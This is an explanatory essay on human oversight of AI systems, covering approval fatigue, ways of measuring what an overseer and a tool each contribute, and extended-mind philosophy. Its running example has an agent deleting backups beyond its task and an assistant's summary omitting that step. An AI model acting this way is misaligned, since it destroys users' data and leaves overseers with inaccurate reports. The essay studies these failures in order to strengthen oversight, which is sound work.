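# AI Tools and Human Capability in the Oversight of AI Systems

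## What oversight asks of a person and two ways to strengthen it

In human oversight of an AI system, a person monitors and interprets what the system does, and corrects or stops the system when something goes wrong. The overseer may be a specialist, such as a senior radiologist who audits a scan-reading program's output, or an ordinary user who approves the actions of an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little further instruction. Lawmakers rely on such people. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

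There are two ways to make an overseer better at this work: supplying AI tools that summarise, check or criticise what the system has produced, and building the overseer's internal capability, meaning what the person can notice, judge and explain without any tool. The two can help each other, but they can also conflict, because a tool that improves results this year may leave its user with weaker judgement next year. To find out whether this happens, we need to know what oversight requires of a person and how to measure what the person and the tool each contribute.

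### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as supervision of a system by at least one natural person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk and derive four conditions from that purpose.

The overseer needs causal power, meaning that some available action would make a real difference. For a factory robot, this might be pressing a stop button. For a program that ranks university applicants, the freedom to disregard the ranking may be enough. A stop button that doesn't work gives only a "pseudo-option". The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help. This knowledge can have gaps as long as it is sufficient for the purpose.

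The third condition, self-control, covers attention as well as sobriety and sleep. If supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails, however good the controls are. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which ordinary working life can undermine even when no one acts with malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfair AI rankings and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict.

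Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Competence allows a person to meet all four conditions, so it is not a fifth. The two ways to strengthen an overseer affect different conditions. According to Sterz and colleagues' overview of what helps and hinders oversight, explanations of a system's output, readable displays and the preselection of doubtful cases all improve epistemic access. Training can improve all four conditions.

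A newer definition explicitly allows for tools. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a deliberate human activity, possibly with technological support, in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. They distinguish three levels of ambition. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person must recognise bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding level is synergy, also called complementarity, in which the person and AI together do better than either would alone.

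That last level matters because developers often build a system to outperform human experts, and an organisation then appoints those same experts to supervise it. An overseer who is worse than the system on average can still be useful by catching some of its errors, but someone has to check that this is happening.

### Why AI agents make the job harder

Even simple outputs can overwhelm a careful reviewer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

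An agent gives its user much more to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists reasoning traces, choices of software tools, changing plans and exchanges between components, all of which appear faster than a person can meaningfully review them. The user also has to supervise the agent while trying to get a job done. The problem grows when there are several agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, warns that the oversight process can become overloaded before people can intervene.

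Oversight is difficult because of the skill it requires, as well as the volume of work to check. Reid and colleagues point out that software is fairly easy to check because programs can test other programs and errors surface quickly. Checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. Even in software, an agent can take its user beyond what they know. Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced developers who use agents to write in a programming language that is new to them.

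The usual safeguard is the approval prompt, where the agent asks permission before it acts. It gives the user causal power, since the user can refuse, but it often fails on the other conditions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run the script setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

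Attention wears out too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or information overload. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both named this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability.

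Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but the decline over a session is what one would expect if attention fades.

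### Four relations between a person and a tool

If people cannot keep up unaided, the obvious response is to give them AI help. What that does to the overseer depends on how the two work together. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, offer a compact notation for the possibilities, with A for the person and E for the tool:

- **A + E**: the person and the tool work side by side. They may achieve more together than apart, but the tool is not there to change how the person thinks.
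- **A[E]**: the tool extends the person. The two are so closely coupled that A operates as one individual with E among their mental resources.
- **A ← E**: the tool replaces or overrides the person.
- **Aᴱ**: the person has internalised what the tool does and can now do it, at least roughly, without the tool.

The same translation program can have several of these relations to its user. Someone who feeds a whole novel into the program and accepts the output has outsourced the task. Someone who studies the output and picks up elegant turns of phrase has internalised part of it. A regular user who knows a little of both languages may work interactively, passing some sentences to the program, learning where it fails, and correcting translations that make no sense. Hernández-Orallo and Vold count this as extension and expect it to produce better translations than the person or the program could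 alone.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a "cognitive extender" as an external element, physical or virtual, coupled to a person to enable or improve cognition in such a way that "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when it is removed. This excludes learning, because pupils keep what they learned after the teacher leaves. The words "or more than" allow for atrophy, where the person ends up worse than before they had the tool. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[∅] for a person whose extender is missing, and they see the safety problem in this state, because people become vulnerable when the tool is withdrawn or suddenly fails.

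The idea of extension comes from the extended mind thesis, the philosophical view that things outside the head can form part of a person's thinking. This view is too broad for oversight. A pocket calculator can extend its user's arithmetic even if the user knows only which buttons to press and never catches a mistake. An overseer who uses an AI checker in that way will pass on every error the checker makes. For oversight, extension therefore has to mean that the person still does part of the judging and can catch some of the tool's errors. If the person simply approves whatever result the tool gives, the tool has replaced the overseer.

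### Effects with a tool and effects of it

In research on computers in education, *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. Effects with a technology occur while a person is using it, and effects of it are the "cognitive residue" that remains when the person later works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* (Salomon, 1998) illustrates the difference with a metronome. A pianist may play more rhythmically while the metronome ticks, which is an effect with it. If practice with the metronome improves the pianist's general sense of rhythm, that is an effect of it.

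The first kind of effect does not guarantee the second, and neither is automatic. Salomon and colleagues argue that both depend on the person's "mindful engagement". In *Person-plus*, Perkins (1993) describes the hope that people will exploit a tool simply because it is within reach, which he calls the "fingertip effect" and regards as a sham. His example is students with word processors, who could have restructured their essays but mostly used the software to fix spelling and grammar and get tidy printouts.

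Perkins also distinguishes the "person-solo", the individual without resources, from the "person-plus", the individual together with the notebook, computer or colleagues at hand. He thinks schools test the person-solo far too much, since adults rarely work that way. His point applies to overseers too, since they will normally have their tools. But a tool can fail or give a wrong answer, and then what the overseer can do without it matters a great deal, so overseers' performance needs to be measured both with and without their tools.

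### Four scores

Together, these distinctions require four measurements of the same kind of task. The example figures come from an imaginary test in which an examiner plants 100 errors in AI-written work.

| Score | What it measures | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, before | The overseer's starting capability | 60 |
| Tool alone | What the tool achieves with no overseer | 80 |
| The pair | Performance with the tool in use | 80 or 88 |
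| Person alone, afterwards | What the person retains after a period of tool use | 50 |

Most research does not measure all four scores. The most common design compares the pair with the person alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) uses "human augmentation" for a pair that beats the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for a pair that beats both the person and the AI. The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, the pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the pairs averaged 0.35 standard deviations *below* whichever of the two was better alone. The experiments varied widely, so neither average predicts any particular case. Vaccaro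 and colleagues add that their estimates do not establish what happens to skill over time, which the fourth score measures. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) counts a pair as successful only if it beats both members and the person's independent ability, tested periodically without AI, holds steady or improves.

In the imaginary test, the reviewer alone finds 60 of the 100 errors and the tool alone finds 80. Suppose the pair finds the same 80 as the tool. That is 20 more than the reviewer finds alone, but the reviewer has added nothing, because the tool would have found the same 80 unattended. If the pair found only 75, the reviewer would have made the result worse by rejecting at least five of the tool's correct findings.

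Suppose instead that the pair finds 88 and keeps all the tool's finds. The reviewer has then caught 8 of the 20 errors that the tool missed. This is a real contribution, though smaller than it might have been. A reviewer who finds 60% of errors in general, and whose successes are statistically independent of the tool's, would catch 60% of those 20, or 12. The pair would then reach

0.80 + (0.20 × 0.60) = 0.92,

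or 92 errors.

The reviewer might catch 8 errors instead of 12 for two reasons. The errors the tool misses may also be harder for people to find, or the reviewer may have relaxed because the tool raised no alarm. The second would be a form of automation bias (following a machine's advice, or its silence, against other available evidence). The totals don't show which explanation is right, since a reviewer who finds 60 errors alone might have found all 20 of the tool's misses or none of them. The examiner therefore has to record *which* errors comparable reviewers find without the tool. If they also find 8 of those 20, the tool hasn't made the reviewer less vigilant, but if they find 12, it has led the reviewer to miss four. The examiner should count false alarms too, because a reviewer who marks every line as wrong will find all 100 errors without telling them apart from correct lines.

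Anthropic's experiment allows a version of this calculation with real data. The company ran its classifier, a program that blocks risky commands, on the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. The classifier blocked 937 and missed 116. The testers refused 143, but only 6 of those were among the classifier's misses. If the two checks had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the misses. Deference can't explain the shortfall, because the testers decided without seeing the classifier's verdict. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, so more than a thousand human judgements would have added only 6 to the classifier's total. However, the experiment did not test people who were using the classifier's output to direct their attention, and it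 did not retest anyone later.

The fourth score requires that later test. Suppose the reviewer works with the tool for a year, then faces 100 new planted errors of equal difficulty without it, and finds 50. That is 38 fewer than the 88 found with the tool. The reviewer could find only 60 alone to begin with, so 28 of the 38 are due to the tool's absence. The other 10 suggest a change in the person, and they are what Hernández-Orallo and Vold's "more than" refers to. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) insist on this separation in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, arguing that a worse result after someone removes a useful tool is not, by itself, evidence that using it did any damage.

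Even the 10-point drop is not yet evidence of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that people change over time with or without AI, so the proper comparison is with similar people who had a different history. If a second group of reviewers also began at 60, worked for the year without the tool and slipped to 55, the tool accounts for only 5 of the 10 points. If practice instead raised the second group to 65, the tool's users are 15 points behind where they might have been, and part of that gap is learning that never took place. But a reviewer who scored 70 alone after a year with the tool, while the comparison group stayed at 60, would have internalised something from it.

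## When a tool counts as part of a person's thinking

If an overseer does worse after losing access to a tool, some philosophers would say that the overseer has lost part of their own thinking as well as a piece of equipment. Their argument matters for oversight because an overseer's job is to check, and a tool qualifies as part of the mind partly because its user trusts it without checking.

### Three ways to rotate a shape

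In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine a person who has to judge whether each shape on a computer screen would fit into a socket. The person might rotate the shape in imagination, or press a button to rotate it on the screen. In a science-fiction version, the person has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does.

Using the implant seems to be thinking as much as using the imagination is. The button and the computer do the same computational work as the implant, and the only evident difference is that they are outside the head. Clark and Chalmers argue that we can't appeal to that difference, because the dispute is about whether thinking stops at the skull. So if rotation by the implant is part of thinking, rotation on the screen is too.

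The computer game Tetris, where players fit falling shapes into gaps, has a button for turning pieces. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's calculation that turning a piece by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 in the imagination. Players also turn pieces to find out whether they fit. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier.

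Clark and Chalmers draw from such cases what later writers call the parity principle. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does something we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head. The person and the computer form a "coupled system", in which each affects the other and both influence what the person does. Removing the computer lowers performance, just as removing part of the brain would.

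One objection is that a calculator can't be part of a person's thinking because, unlike a brain, it can be left at home. Clark and Chalmers reply that brains also lose abilities temporarily, for example through sleep or drink. In their view, a resource is coupled to a person closely enough if it is generally there when the person needs it.

### Otto's notebook and the four conditions

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from mental processes to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks in the notebook, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers the address and goes there too.

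We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened his notebook, because the entry plays the same role in his life as the memory does in hers. They also imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so the two men hold different beliefs although their brains are the same.

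Four features make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without the notebook when it would be relevant (constant use). He can easily get at its contents (easy access). He automatically accepts what he reads there (automatic endorsement). And he consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why it is in the notebook (past endorsement). Clark and Chalmers think past endorsement may not be necessary, since people might acquire ordinary beliefs without being aware of it, but they consider the other three crucial.

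Suppose an overseer uses an AI assistant to summarise logs. Overnight, an agent tidies a company's customer records and leaves a log of 6,000 lines. In the morning the assistant reduces the log to one paragraph, reporting that the agent merged 212 duplicate records and that every step succeeded. The assistant leaves out a logged step in which the agent deleted a folder of backups to free disk space.

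The assistant meets the condition of constant use if the overseer never signs off a night's work without it, even though the overseer has no access to it at home. Clark and Chalmers ask only that a resource be available when it would be useful. They allow that one person might rely on another in this way within a single domain, as a regular customer might rely on a waiter to remember their favourite dishes.

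The overseer can also easily access the assistant's summary, but the deleted backups appear only in the log. The overseer needed a summary because the log was too long to read.

Automatic endorsement of the summary depends on the overseer's habits. After fifty accurate summaries in a row, an overseer may accept the next one without thinking. An overseer who checks the summary against a few random stretches of the log every morning does not meet this condition.

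The summary does not meet the past endorsement condition. Otto wrote down things he had already learned, whereas the overseer knew nothing about the night's work before the summary appeared. The overseer may have approved of the assistant in general when the company bought it, but that isn't the same as accepting the claims in this summary.

Clark and Chalmers themselves doubted that past endorsement is necessary, but Rupert (2004) shows in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* that dropping this condition has absurd results. Anyone with a telephone would already have correct beliefs about every listed number, because they can call directory assistance, get a number easily and accept it without question. An overseer would likewise believe the contents of a summary before opening it. Causing the information to exist is not enough either. Rupert points out that one keystroke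 can create an enormous database whose contents the person has never grasped, and clicking "summarise" is much the same.

Rupert thinks keeping the condition is also a problem, because it gives special status to what once went on in the person's own consciousness. Clark and Chalmers wanted to show that the boundary between person and world has no such status.

The unread summary is therefore a poor candidate for a belief, but the assistant might still be part of the overseer's thinking, as the Tetris button is part of the player's. If the overseer had read the whole log and condensed it mentally, we would call that thinking, so by the parity principle the assistant's condensing counts too. The missing backups don't change this, because human readers also overlook things. A tool can therefore pass the test for extended thinking and still be bad for oversight.

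### The trouble with automatic endorsement

The more readily the overseer accepts the summaries, the more the assistant resembles Otto's notebook, and the less likely the overseer is to catch a mistake. An overseer who accepts every summary automatically is no longer overseeing, so the tool has replaced the person in the sense used earlier, even though on Clark and Chalmers's account it has come closer to being part of the person's mind.

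In *Taking iPhone Seriously*, Record and Miller recount an exchange between Clark and the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Sterelny had argued that notebooks lie in shared space where other people can tamper with them, so their users must guard against deception in a way that they need not with their own memories. Clark conceded that if Otto grew suspicious and began to double-check the notebook, it would at that point no longer clearly count as part of his mind, but he thought such occasions were rare.

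Record and Miller think such cases are common, and give the example of a driver who navigates with a smartphone. Skilled users don't simply trust the directions, and they shouldn't. Clark's account can handle a duty to *monitor*, which means staying alert to signs of trouble, but has difficulty with a duty to *check*, or actively test the device. Record and Miller also argue that how far we should trust an instrument depends on our responsibilities as well as its reliability. A summary that is good enough for a casual reader may not be good enough for someone about to authorise a deletion.

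They mention another reply Clark could have given. When people doubt a hazy memory, it is still their memory. By parity, a tool could remain part of the mind while its user checks it. This reply would remove the conflict, but Clark would have to drop automatic endorsement as a requirement.

In *Extended circularity*, a chapter of *Extended Epistemology*, Carter and Kallestrup add the condition that the user must have reliable, non-circular grounds for thinking the resource reliable. Otto can't find out whether his notebook is trustworthy by looking in it. For the same reason, asking the assistant "Did you leave anything out?" is a weak check on its summary. The overseer needs another source, such as the log or a tool that tends to make different mistakes.

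### Knowledge, ability and epistemic hygiene

A different approach is to ask when a person who relies on a tool *knows* something. In *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, Clark (2015) responds to the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's influential answer that a true belief is knowledge only if it results from the person's cognitive ability.

In Pritchard's example, a man called Temp reads the temperature from a thermometer on the wall. The thermometer is broken, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match its reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, but he doesn't know the temperature, because no skill of his makes them true.

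Pritchard therefore requires that a reliable way of forming beliefs be integrated into the person's "cognitive character", so that success is to a significant degree to the person's credit. He does not require that it be *mainly* to their credit, because that would rule out much of what we learn from others. When Jenny asks a passer-by for directions in a strange town, she can gain knowledge even though her success is mostly to the passer-by's credit. But she has to contribute something. She wouldn't ask an obvious tourist or believe an obviously false answer.

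Many overseers are in Jenny's position. If the summary reported 212 merged records in a database that held only 100, a competent overseer would notice. When the summary is accurate, that alertness might be enough for the overseer to know what it reports. But it wouldn't help the overseer notice the missing backups, because a summary that omits them looks normal.

In Otto's case, Pritchard gives weight to Otto noticing his memory failing and deliberately taking up the notebook. Clark objects that he and Chalmers left this out of the story on purpose, because people don't usually examine their memory and decide to rely on it. They just use it. This leads to what Clark calls the extended knowledge dilemma, in which Otto apparently can't have both an extended mind and knowledge from the notebook. If he consciously examines the notebook's reliability, it looks like external equipment, but if he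 doesn't, it seems unable to give him knowledge.

Clark responds that people can practise epistemic hygiene (taking care over which sources they rely on) without being aware of it. He draws on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and weights each source of information by its estimated reliability. In fog, for instance, the brain gives less weight to vision.

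Clark shows how this could apply to a tool by supposing that Temp's helper takes Wednesdays off, so the thermometer is unreliable that day. A second character, Temp2, never consciously notices the pattern, but her brain learns to associate signs of Wednesday with bad readings, and she ignores the thermometer on Wednesdays without knowing why. Otto's brain could check his notebook in the same way, and the notebook could still work as unobtrusively as memory.

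This is a plausible account of how people come to rely on familiar tools, but it depends on feedback. Temp2's brain can learn about Wednesdays only if something distinguishes bad readings from good ones. The overseer who approves the night's work gets no such signal about the backups until someone needs to restore a file, which may not happen for months. Meanwhile, every uneventful morning is evidence that the summaries can be trusted. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen, perhaps because they had learned to trust in a similar way.

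Clark borrows an example from the philosopher Krist Vaesen of a device that supplies the missing feedback. Airport security scanners occasionally project a false image of a suspicious object, which keeps the operator alert and lets supervisors measure that alertness. A company could do the same for its overseers by sometimes removing an important event from a summary and telling them afterwards whether they noticed the omission.

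Clark also sees a use for conscious checking. If a calculator shows a figure far from a rough estimate, only someone who can reflect on the procedure will ask whether the device is faulty or a finger slipped. But he holds that such scrutiny temporarily works against the tool being part of the mind, and that for having a mind, it is only "icing on the cake". He leaves open how designers might combine caution with fluent use. In his later article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he describes building hybrid thinking systems as part of basic human nature and calls for a new way of thinking about the threats and promises of AI. Conscious checking is still necessary for an overseer, whose job largely consists of it.

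In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) more directly drop the requirement that a user automatically endorse what the tool provides. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and agents, can give wrong answers that sound confident, so a careful user doesn't accept their output automatically. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a well-used model is therefore "consulted, not extended" under Clark and Chalmers's conditions. They prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's idea of an AI extender, which depends on what the person loses when the tool is gone and does not require unquestioning trust.

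On this view, an overseer who checks every summary can still have an extended mind, but so can one who checks nothing and could not do the job without the assistant. Oversight therefore needs the narrower sense of extension set out earlier.

### Two objections to extended minds

Some philosophers reject the idea that a tool can be part of a person's thinking. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, argues that being connected to something, however closely, is different from being part of it. The paper opens with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, the nerve cells that lead into a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Adams and Aizawa call inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are connected the "coupling-constitution fallacy". By that reasoning, they say, a rock that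 someone always carried, used and trusted would become part of the person's memory.

Supporters can answer that the argument never rested on connection alone. For Clark and Chalmers, Otto's notebook counts because its entries guide his actions as memories would, and a rock contains no entries. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they think it leaves open when thinking spreads across a closely coupled system. Their answer is that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it represents as true. If that is right, automatic endorsement would count against extension, and an overseer who finds the omission and corrects the record may have a better claim to an extended mind than one who forwards the summary unread.

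Adams and Aizawa propose that thinking is distinguished by particular kinds of causal process and by "non-derived content". A stop sign means "stop" only because people have agreed that it does, so its content is derived. Adams and Aizawa argue that thoughts get their meaning in some other way. Clark's counterexample is a mental image of overlapping circles that stand for overlapping sets. The meaning of the circles is a convention, yet the image can clearly be part of someone's thinking. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention explains how circles on *paper* got their meaning, and that the mental image may have got its meaning differently. No one could picture a car before someone invented cars, but that doesn't make the content of the mental picture a convention.

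By this standard, the words of a log summary are not part of anyone's thinking, because words have derived content. Adams and Aizawa also cite evidence that brains and devices process information differently. They observed that brains could handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while DVD players, mobile phones and personal computers could not. AI programs now do both, so these abilities no longer distinguish brains from machines. But two systems can have the same ability and work on different principles, so brains and devices may still process information differently.

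Rupert proposes instead that thinking is *embedded*, meaning that it takes place in the organism but depends heavily on the surroundings. Suppose you want to speak to a friend who is the only other person in the room. You can find your friend by looking for signs of life, without comparing everything you see with a detailed memory of their face. The room makes the task easier without becoming part of your mind. Rupert adds that we may need to know about one thing to understand another without the first being part of the second. To understand Nazi Germany's invasion of Poland, we need to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. He argues that we should prefer the embedded view if it explains the same findings with less change to our concepts.

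Clark and Chalmers think their view gives simpler explanations. On their view, Otto went to 53rd Street because he believed the museum was there. Saying that he believed the address was in his notebook, and that the notebook gave 53rd Street, adds a step that we would never add for Inga's memory. Leaving out that step works well for Otto, because the notebook is a constant in his life, but badly for the overseer. Anyone who investigates the lost backups will want to know that the overseer approved the night's work because the summary left out the deletion, since that is the step that needs fixing.

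Clark has since moved somewhat closer to his critics' position. In a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, he describes cognition as centred on the organism even when it extends further, with the brain as the core and currently the most active part.

### How a model differs from a notebook

The comparison with Otto fits less well when the tool writes its own entries. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues classify language models as cognitive artifacts, objects that help people perform mental tasks. A word processor is also a cognitive artifact, but the person using it composes the text. A language model can write a whole essay from a short request, so it does most of the composing. The user's wording also steers the result, and Noller counts this steerability among the distinctive features of language models.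 An overseer who asks "Did the merge succeed?" may get a different account of the night's events from one who asks "What did the agent delete?"

Heersmink and colleagues point out that such tools are hard to trust to the right degree because they are opaque inside but "transparent" in use. Users can't see what data shaped an answer or why the model produced it. Yet the interface is so simple and the sentences so easy to read that users hardly notice the tool, much as an experienced carpenter attends to the nail rather than the hammer. This ease can encourage trust that users have no means of justifying, and a user who doesn't already know the subject may be unable to spot a false answer.

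ChatGPT's answers can also change. In March 2023 one member of Heersmink's team asked it when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa and got the answer 1802 once and 1815 another time. In July the answer was 1502, which is about right. The two March answers may differ only because these programs choose their words partly at random, while the July answer may reflect a change to the model. Today's models rarely make such simple mistakes, but the example still shows a difference in kind from Otto's notebook, which would have shown the same date every time unless someone had written in it.

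Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe new information that someone had slipped into his notebook, and they leave the question open. Users of commercial AI routinely face this situation, because the company that makes a model can alter it at any time. An update might improve the summaries on average but shift the errors to places where the overseer has not learned to look. In Clark's story, if the helper started taking Tuesdays off instead of Wednesdays, Temp2's brain would adjust only slowly. Until it did, she would trust bad readings on Tuesdays and ignore good ones on Wednesdays. A service can also disappear. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that reliance on online AI leaves people vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks.

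A model can also change in response to its user. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes systems that learn a person's preferences and habits of reasoning, and that develop along with the person. This usually makes a tool more convenient, but it carries a risk for oversight. If an overseer tends to skip paragraphs about disk space, an assistant that adapts to this might stop writing them, and so leave the deleted backups out of its summary.

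### What depends on the answer

Whether the assistant is literally part of the overseer's mind makes no difference to most practical questions. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, the extended and embedded views disagree about whether parts of the environment are literally parts of the mind. The paper places the practical implications of extension in how, and in what circumstances, a resource becomes integrated with a person's own abilities. Both sides can accept that the overseer missed the backups, and that a random check of the log might have revealed them. The four scores described earlier would also be the same on either view.

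The ethics of interference may be an exception. Clark and Chalmers suggest that in some cases interfering with a person's environment could be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a company's quiet change to an overseer's assistant would be closer to tampering with a memory than to replacing office equipment. But even on the embedded view, there is a good case for telling overseers about such changes, because they need to know where to expect errors.

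The idea matters more when people use it to decide how to make AI safe. Gutoreva and colleagues want designers to treat a person and an AI as a single cognitive system whose two sides regulate each other. They argue that constraining AI as an external system can't make it safe. They recognise the danger of unreflective delegation and recommend that AI systems give justifications, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. These measures are sensible whether or not a person and an AI form a single cognitive system.

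"Co-regulation" is harder to accept as a substitute for external control. Gutoreva and colleagues themselves argue that AI can shape what people attend to before they consciously deliberate, at a level that conventional oversight cannot reach. If that is true, overseers may be unable to tell on their own what an assistant has kept from view, which is a reason for more checking from outside the pair. A colleague who reads part of the raw log without seeing the summary might find the deleted backups, whether or not the assistant is part of the overseer's mind.

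## What it takes for an overseer to understand

Suppose one of the agent's 212 merges joined two records for a J. Novak at the same address, and a colleague who knows the customer confirms that both belonged to one person. The overseer now knows that this merge was correct, but is no better able to judge the other 211 without some idea of how the agent decides which records belong together.

### Knowing that and understanding why

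Toon's *Where is the understanding?* illustrates the difference between knowing and understanding with two people watching a Boeing 747 take off. Tom asks Barbara, an aeronautical engineer, why planes fly. Tom may already know Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of moving air to its pressure, and he may know the shape of the wing. He still doesn't understand flight if he has never thought of applying the principle to wings, or has tried and failed. Similarly, a pupil may believe each step of a proof follows from the last because the teacher says so, without understanding any of them.

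Philosophers often say that people like Tom fail to "grasp" or "see" how the facts fit together, but this is hard to test. Stephen Grimm, whose account Toon reports, makes the idea more definite by suggesting that grasping a principle involves at least being able to apply it to the world and to anticipate how a change in one variable changes the others. Barbara has both abilities and can say what would happen if the wings were flat, or if a plane tried to fly in a vacuum.

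The philosopher Alison Hills gives a longer list in *Understanding Why* (2016). On her account, a person who understands why something is so can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can reason from the explanation to the fact and back, and can do the same in a similar case where the details differ. A good memory can't supply this last ability, since a person can repeat an explanation word for word and still be unable to apply it when the case changes.

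Even the person who finds a proof can lack some of these abilities. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that the mathematician Peter Scholze finished a long proof but was not certain it was correct. The argument had so many parts that he found it hard to tell how much each would change if he adjusted a parameter. Predicting those changes is almost exactly Grimm's second ability. He later asked whether Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, could settle whether his was correct.

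These abilities let an overseer foresee mistakes. Suppose the agent merges any two records that share a name and an address. An overseer who understands this can predict that if a father and son are both called J. Novak and live together, the agent will merge their records. Knowing only that the last fifty merges were correct would give the overseer no reason to expect this mistake.

### Barbara's pen and paper

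Toon argues that people often exercise the abilities Grimm and Hills describe partly on paper, rather than entirely in their heads. His example is Dutch roll, a motion in which a plane's nose swings from side to side while the plane rolls from wing to wing. A crosswind might turn the nose to the left, which gives the right wing more lift and so rolls the plane to the left. The equations for this motion fill a page of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

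Barbara remembers the principles and the facts about the plane, but can't connect them in her head, so she writes down simplified equations and sketches a tilted plane. She adds arrows to show how she expects it to move, then draws it again as it would be a moment later. Without pen and paper, she might not even be able to say how a change in one quantity would affect another. Yet no one would hesitate to say she understands Dutch roll. Toon concludes that her understanding consists partly in what she does on the page, just as most people need to write out the steps to multiply 567 by 843.

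Toon argues that someone who needs to work things out on paper can still understand them. We don't say that people who use paper can't do arithmetic, only that they can't do *mental* arithmetic. If we insisted on understanding without any aids, we might have to conclude that scientists understand far less of the world than we think.

Another objection is that Barbara is following a procedure by rote. Toon replies that people who do this get stuck when something changes. If Tom asked about wings swept back like those of a military jet, Barbara could work out the difference, although she would need her pen again. Someone else could memorise a procedure, carry it out without aids, and still understand nothing. So we can learn little about whether people understand from whether they use aids.

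A subtler objection is that the paper helps Barbara reach her understanding, but once she has it, the understanding is all in her head and she can throw the paper away. Toon sees no reason to assume that the sketches get copied into the brain at some point. This seems to be a question for experiment, and the answer may differ between people. If Barbara can answer new questions about Dutch roll without her notes, she has internalised what she did on the page. If she can't, she still understands Dutch roll when she has her notes, and an examiner who banned them would underrate her.

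The hardest problem is deciding when access to information counts as understanding. Suppose Tom is at his computer with the address of MIT's online course. All the relevant information is available to him, and with enough time he might come to understand Dutch roll, but he doesn't understand it now. Toon offers what he calls rough and ready considerations. Extended understanding should be at least as demanding as extended belief, so he borrows Clark and Chalmers's conditions that a resource be reliably available, easy to access and automatically endorsed. The course material isn't easy for Tom to access if he has to puzzle through it with the help of other sources. He would also answer questions slowly and hesitantly, which makes us less willing to say that someone understands.

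### When a model does the connecting

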